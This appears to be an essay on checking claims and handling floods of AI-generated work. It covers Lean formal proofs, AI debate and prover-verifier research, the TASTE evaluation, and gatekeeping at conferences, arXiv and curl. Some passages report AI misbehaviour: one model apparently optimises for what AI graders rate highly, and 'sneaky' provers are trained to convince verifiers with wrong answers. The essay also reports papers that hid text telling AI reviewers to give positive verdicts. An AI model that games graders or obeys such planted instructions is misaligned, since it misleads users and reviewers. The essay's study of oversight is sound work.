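Much of the rest of the story depends on Tartaglia's word, since he wrote most of the accounts quoted in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*. Even the dates are uncertain. History News Network says the two men deposited their problems on 22 February, ten days after the date Katscher gives for Tartaglia finding the rule. Tartaglia told Cardano the rule in 1539, and Cardano published it in 1545. Tartaglia said Cardano had sworn to keep it secret. Cardano's assistant Lodovico Ferrari, who said he was present, denied this, and no one could settle the dispute by substituting numbers into an equation.

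### Sealed notes and anagrams

Other scholars kept a discovery secret by publishing it in scrambled form. In 1610 Galileo sent out a string of letters that could be rearranged into the Latin for "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". He thought Saturn had a companion on each side, but he was seeing its ring through a poor telescope. In 1656 Huygens published an anagram which correctly stated that a thin, flat ring surrounded the planet. The two anagrams were equally good evidence of who had made a claim and when, but neither helped show which claim was right. They were also not very reliable as records of what the author had meant, since Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into a clumsy line of Latin about two moons of Mars.

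The Academy of Sciences in Paris accepted sealed notes for the same purpose. Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving in the French army, sent it a note on random processes in February 1940 and died that June. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, the seal showed that Doeblin had anticipated later work by others, but mathematicians still had to read the proofs to check whether they were correct. Today an author can publish a file's hash instead, which also doesn't show whether the file's contents are correct.

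### How Lean checks a proof

Substitution can show that a particular number solves an equation, but not that a rule holds for every number or that an equation has no solution, because there are infinitely many numbers to try. Those claims need a proof, which someone has to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right.

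Hales then set out to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. The proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

Lean is the proof assistant, or proof-checking software, that mathematicians use most. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, since an even number is twice a whole number. She then rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), citing a rule of arithmetic, and concludes that the sum is also twice a whole number. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

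Lean's kernel checks each step the same way, wherever the step came from. A person can guess, or an AI model can produce a thousand wrong proofs before it finds a right one, and the reader still needs to trust only the kernel and the rules. Proofs can also cite theorems that Lean has already checked, and its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 of them.

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its system had generated in 11 days.

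The evidence that checking keeps errors out is thin. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). But three papers picked at random from the release would all lack Lean code about one time in six. The way Lean's kernel works is a better argument for checking, though kernels can have bugs too. In 2026, Lean's developers had to fix a bug that affected the kernel's soundness, meaning its guarantee never to accept a false proof.

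### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof came with a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. Written versions were more than 250,000 pages long and would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

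A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities had checked four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
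- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages.

The last check is good corroboration because a bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another that someone else wrote from scratch. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers read only an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with them.

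Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 28 minutes to check the proof on a large computer and another took just over three minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a system from the family that had helped to find the proof was also helping to test it. This would be a problem if readers had to rely on that system's report, but Sutherland published the files and instructions, so anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test.

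Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. It also claimed to prove the hypothesis but was written for people to read. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Torres also points out that the checks on Alpöge's code do not explain the proof. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they may need years to work out why.

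### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but only a person can judge whether that statement is what the author meant. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement is two lines long and uses definitions that experts had already examined. In words, it is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

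Even a short statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's whole numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If a programmer asks only for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the request.

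Some statements are too long for most people to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, since a careless error in the definitions would probably have made the theorem unprovable. This argument is reasonable for accidental errors, but it gives little protection against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

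Readers may also assume that the code proves more than it does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every paper's main theorem. A reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would have been misled about one paper in eight, much as a busy user might be misled by an agent's report of "all clean".

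### Debate between models before a weaker judge

Nobody can write a formal statement of "this merger is a bad idea" or "this news story is misleading". In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way for a weak judge to check a strong source. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a person decides who won. The judge does not have to examine the whole question. For example, if one model claims that a chess position is lost, the other can name the move it thinks saves the game, the first can reply, and the judge needs to follow only that line of play.

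The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI models debated questions about long stories that they could read but the judges could not, with each model arguing for one of two answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often.

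It probably helped that the debaters could quote from the story and that software marked each quotation that really appeared in it. This gave the judges some evidence they could rely on without trusting the debaters, and a debate about a merger would have much less. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

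Salman Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on something closer to real disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single AI. It helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics, who presumably needed the help most.

The hardest problem for debate is an argument with a hundred steps, each of which looks plausible. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, which leaves the judge with no reason to prefer the honest side. Langbein's doubts about defence lawyers apply here too.

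### Training models to write solutions that others can follow

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

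As training went on, people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions less clear, and people checking them made nearly twice as many mistakes as before. However, the model trained for clarity gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone.

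The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to be told which solutions were wrong. It may help with unfamiliar problems of a similar kind, but an overseer would have to rely on it without being able to test it on the cases that matter most.

An overseer who wants cheap checks therefore has to look at what kind of claim an agent is making:

| Agent's claim | Cheapest good check | What the check leaves open |
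|---|---|---|
| "This input crashes the program" | Run the program on that input | Whether any user would enter it |
| "The program never crashes" | A formal proof, checked by software | Whether the proof's assumptions fit the real computer |
| "The contract lets us cancel" | A debate with marked quotations | A flaw that neither side mentions |
| "This is the better research plan" | None | Nearly everything, until someone does the research |

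### Judging research proposals

The last row matters because AI companies hope to have AI do more of their safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick out good research proposals. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

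The researchers found the task hard too. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree about which proposal was better 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

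The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so this was only just distinguishable from guessing, and the other models did no better than chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, as the title of her post announces: *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*

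Part of the trouble was that the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would average nine. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so developers can probably correct a fault like this.

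A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. A more fundamental limit is that the labels record what a researcher preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally be right and still be marked wrong.

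### Whether the gap is widening

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A plausible explanation is that when a computer can grade the answers, a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the successes, whereas research proposals need slow and inconsistent human graders.

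The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is what one would expect from training against imperfect checks.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tested whether models can design experiments and learn from the results. On eight open-ended AI research problems, a model chose the experiments and a separate agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human experts with an estimated 2.3 times less computing (range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025,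 compared with every 14 months before that.

That is a remarkable result for a skill that people often call taste. But each problem had a score, so the models got feedback after every experiment on whether they were getting closer. They did not have to choose which problem was worth working on, a task closer to what TASTE examines. The speed-up also depends on the measure, since the models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

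Teaching models judgement on tasks without a score may be easier than the TASTE results suggest. In a test on management research pitches, language models trained on years of journals' publication decisions beat panels of editors at sorting the pitches into four levels of quality. The editors were right 42% of the time and leading models without that training 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Editors' decisions are not the same as truth, but the result shows that a model can learn from a large record of human judgements even when nobody can write down the rule behind them.

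So there is good evidence of a gap, but much less evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring both kinds of task the same way over several years, and TASTE has existed only since August. With 92 pairs, its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so it could miss a noticeable improvement in a model between two runs.

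## Gatekeeping when reports outnumber readers

AI models can write research proposals, papers and bug reports much faster than experts can read and judge them. Institutions that receive more reports than they can read rely on gatekeepers, the people or programs that decide which reports get attention. English printing had gatekeepers in the 16th century, and conferences, paper archives and software projects are adding new ones in 2026.

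### Why volume is a different problem from forgery

Suppose a screen passes 90% of good reports and 10% of bad ones. If people send in 100 good reports and 100 bad ones, 90% of the reports that pass are good. If they send in 100 good reports and 1,900 bad ones, only 32% are good, although the screen works as well as before.

| Reports sent in | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passes that are good | Screening time at 15 minutes each |
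|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good, 100 bad | 90 | 10 | 90% | 50 hours |
| 100 good, 1,900 bad | 90 | 190 | 32% | 500 hours |
| 1,000 good, 1,000 bad | 900 | 100 | 90% | 500 hours |

Passing the screen has a likelihood ratio of 9 in every row. A forger lowers that ratio by making bad reports look like good ones. A flood of bad reports doesn't change the ratio, but it lowers the prior odds that a report is good, here from 1:1 to 1:19. For 90% of the passed reports to be good again, the screen would have to pass only about 0.5% of bad ones. A second, independent screen of equal quality would raise the share of good reports among those passed from 32% to 81%, but it would also reject nine more good reports.

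The reports in the last row are no worse than those in the first, but there are ten times as many. Readers who still have 50 hours must either give each report a minute and a half or leave nine in ten unread. Ferrara's list of assumptions that generative AI undermines includes the belief that a person can review the important items.

### The Stationers' Company and the Royal Society

Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print itself made texts more reliable. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy. A press produced hundreds of nearly identical copies, so scholars in different cities could compare the same page and send the printer corrections for the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius improved his atlas this way from 1570 until his death in 1598.

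Adrian Johns's *The Nature of the Book* (1998) argues that early readers lacked confidence in print. Pirates reprinted whatever sold, often carelessly. By about 1525, according to a feature on Johns's book, unauthorised versions of Martin Luther's German Bible were appearing at ninety times the rate of authorised ones. Even authorised books varied. According to the Austin Chronicle's article on the book, no two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio were alike. In Johns's view, people made some books credible by controlling who could print them.

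In England much of that control belonged to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Its charter of 1557 restricted printing to its members, with a few exceptions, and let its officers search printing houses. A member claimed the right to a book by entering the title in the Company's register. For much of the next 140 years, the law separately required a licenser, often a bishop's chaplain, to approve the text. The licence showed that an official had not objected to the book, but neither it nor the register entry showed whether the contents were true.

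The Royal Society's charter let it license books, and Fellows often read a work before the council approved it. The Society also kept a register of who had reported a discovery and when, and from 1665 its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, published a journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. Johns calls the register and the journal "twin bulwarks of a new form of learned practice" (passage copied in *Johns 2009*) and traces the distant origins of peer review to these experiments with print (*Johns on Piracy*, 2012). These controls came closer to judging content than the Stationers' did. Even so, when the Society took over the journal in 1752, it announced that it did not vouch for the truth of the papers, which rested on their authors' credit.

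Eisenstein and Johns are partly explaining different things. Her account better explains how errors were corrected over decades, and his better explains what evidence a London buyer in 1660 had for trusting a book. A 1631 edition of the Bible supports both. The king's own printers left out the word "not", so that it commanded readers to commit adultery. Their official standing did not prevent the error, and the press reproduced it about a thousand times, but the copies were alike enough that everyone knew which edition to destroy. *Early Modern Herbals and the Book Trade* (2022) finds Johns's idea of the stationers' "credit" of limited use and says that he confuses plagiarism with piracy. Nobody has shown by measurement that licensed books were more accurate than unlicensed ones.

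The harms are clearer. John Locke complained in the 1690s that the Company's monopoly on Latin authors made those books expensive and badly printed. Licensers suppressed religious and political dissent, and in 1664 the government executed the printer John Twyn over a book that justified rebellion.

Licensers also had too much to read. When royal control of the press collapsed in 1641, the number of pamphlets surged, and the bookseller George Thomason collected about 22,000 publications over the next two decades. Parliament restored licensing in 1643. John Milton objected the following year, in *Areopagitica*, that a licenser needed to be unusually learned, yet the job would make him "the perpetual reader of unchosen books and pamphlets". Milton predicted that anyone fit for the job would soon quit and leave it to the ignorant or the greedy. Parliament let licensing lapse for good in 1695.

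### Conferences and preprint servers

Expert reviewers now have the job that Milton described. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its committee thought it would likely receive 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The committee adopted the rules, but STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers.

AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding it, and someone who has done so cannot answer questions at a conference. This worries the committee more than false papers do. It therefore limited each author to five submissions, made the papers and the authors' names public, and required a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible author explains the work. Under STOC's video instructions, a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, but nobody has to watch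 the videos. At 25 minutes each, watching them all once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

Machine learning has grown faster still. According to the STOC committee, submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. The more important rule limits newcomers to one paper unless they have a co-author with enough experience to review for the conference.

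Researchers also post papers on preprint servers, which make them public before peer review. The largest, arXiv, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total.

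In October the preprint server received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is not enough to show that the cap failed, because submissions might have grown by more than 4% without it. But the cap applies only to the person who submits, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

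Avasthi (2026) objects that the server has let its moderators' spare time determine how much science enters the record each month. That is fair, and the cap is a real loss if the papers over it are good. But moderators' time is limited with or without a cap, and without one they would have to look at each paper more briefly or make everyone wait longer.

### Software maintainers and AI-found flaws

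The volunteers and small teams who maintain free software have been flooded first with bad reports and then with good ones. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examines an early AI security report that described a flaw in a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. By the autumn, Stenberg was writing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring and that the challenge was now a high volume of accurate ones.

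In one week in October, curl received about ten reports a day, and Stenberg says each takes hours to days to assess. If the average were four hours, assessing them would take five people working full-time.

Anthropic scanned curl's code in the autumn and sent the project 45 reports of security vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
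|---|---|
| A vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

91% of the reports pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were right to call it a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference. The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A maintainer who had learned from the other reports to trust the scanner might have made that change.

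The same bottleneck appears across Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts the number of possible flaws the company had found at more than 29,000, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. By 2 November the total was almost 38,000, of which the company's public ledger listed 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the listed flaws using an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck. Leaving out duplicates and withdrawn reports, 217 flaws were marked fixed, 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers, and 193 were waiting to be reported.

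In the eight weeks before that, the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number marked fixed by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Duplicates had risen from two to 1,670, which suggests that other people were finding the same flaws while the reports waited.

The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in the ledger. But Anthropic agrees that human checking is the bottleneck, so the dispute is over how bad the backlog is.

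Maintainers have responded by sharing the work. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that attackers will also see these flaws sooner, so serious ones stay private. Another 25 reports arrived from Anthropic's scanner in the week of 5 December, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that the team had put them all aside until after its next release.

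### Four remedies and whom they exclude

Each of the main ways to shorten the queue keeps out some people whose reports are good.

| Remedy | Good reports it loses |
|---|---|
| Charge or ration senders | Those from people who cannot pay, who gain nothing by reporting, or who have a lot to report |
| Require a person who can explain the work | Correct results that nobody understands yet, and work by people who present badly or cannot show their faces |
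| Let AI screen first | Unusual work, and anything that falls in the model's blind spots |
| Close the gate to strangers | Those from newcomers, outsiders and people changing fields |

A fee can separate good reports from bad ones even if the gatekeeper cannot. Suppose that acceptance is worth $100 to a sender and the screen works as before. Someone with a good report expects to gain $90 by sending it, and someone with a bad one expects to gain $10. If sending is free, both will send, but a $20 fee makes only the good report worth sending. This works only if senders know whether their reports are good. The fee would also stop a volunteer who reports a flaw as a favour.

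Stopping rewards should have a similar effect. Stenberg's project stopped paying for confirmed vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. Invented reports had nearly vanished by spring, but the models were improving over the same months, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from ending the payments.

A limit on how many reports each person can submit costs senders no money and gives them a reason to choose their best work. It is hardest on honest people who write a lot, such as the junior researchers ICLR mentions, who have a backlog of good papers that careless reviewers rejected. It also does little to stop someone who can submit under many names.

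STOC's video rule makes an author show some understanding, which may be harder to fake than fluent prose. In October, Stenberg's weekly email described code contributors who pasted in long AI explanations. He suspected they did so because they did not understand the change their own agent had made. But the rule does not test whether a result is correct. A mathematician can explain a mistaken proof well, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean accepted in November 2026, would probably fail the test because it is too long for anyone to have read. The rule suits a conference, where people come to learn from one another, better than it suits bug reports, where a program that triggers the fault is more useful than a good explanation. Under STOC's call for papers, authors with a reason not to appear on camera can ask for an exception, but they have to justify it.

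AI screening is the only one of the four that adds reading capacity. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, will give every 2027 submission an AI review aimed at factual errors, and curl uses AI to check proposed changes before a person approves them. A screen costs little to run, but senders can run it too and revise a bad report until it passes. Some have tried to instruct the screen. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to give a positive verdict. Wrongful rejections also go unnoticed unless someone inspects a sample of the rejected reports.

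Rejecting reports from strangers relies on the sender's standing, as gentlemen's honour did. ICLR reports that in 2026 about 20% of its submissions had no author qualified to review. The conference turned away a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. On these figures, rejecting every newcomer's paper unread would have cut submissions by a fifth and lost about 9% of the papers that ICLR accepted. ICLR chose instead to allow newcomers one paper each, and it admits that this rule tempts qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

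Refusing outside contributions would have harmed curl more than accepting them. Stenberg says in his email of 5 December that the project will have merged code from more first-time authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, and he credits AI with giving many of them the help and confidence they needed.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should base their authority less on making discoveries and more on judging and curating research. That would increase the number of skilled reviewers, provided universities rewarded reviewing as they now reward publication.

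### What people miss when they review AI's work

All these remedies leave the final decision to a person, so it matters how well people review what reaches them. A well-established finding is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images like those from baggage scanners. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of written reports, reviewers will miss a growing share of AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

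People also defer to a machine's answer when it is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, and the others 85%. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it suggests that some training in AI does not eliminate this deference.

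In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag them. Offices may have the same problem if rejecting an agent's report means redoing the work, while approving it takes one click. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

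Tired reviewers may have AI write their entire reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 entirely. Detectors make mistakes, but if the estimate is even roughly right, AI reviewed some papers that people had written with its help, and both the papers and the reviews were submitted under people's names.

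AI can help reviewers by criticising their reviews rather than writing them. At ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had a model show randomly chosen reviewers where their comments were vague or mistaken, before authors saw the reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews, and evaluators generally preferred the new versions. The feedback made reviews clearer and more informative, but the experiment did not show that it improved the conference's decisions.

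The best evidence that a design helped comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In a trial with about 106,000 women, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, one group's scans were first scored for risk by software. Two radiologists then read the highest-scoring scans, and one read the rest. This group needed 44% fewer readings than the group screened the normal way, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with no significant increase in false alarms. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. A 2026 follow-up found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the lighter workload had not led radiologists to miss more of them.

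The software determined how much attention each scan got, but a person still looked at every one. A staff of specialists can do that for 50,000 scans, but not for millions of agent reports. The radiologists were also doing a familiar task with a known right answer, and a missed cancer was usually discovered within about two years. Someone who approves a false report from an AI agent may never learn that it was false.
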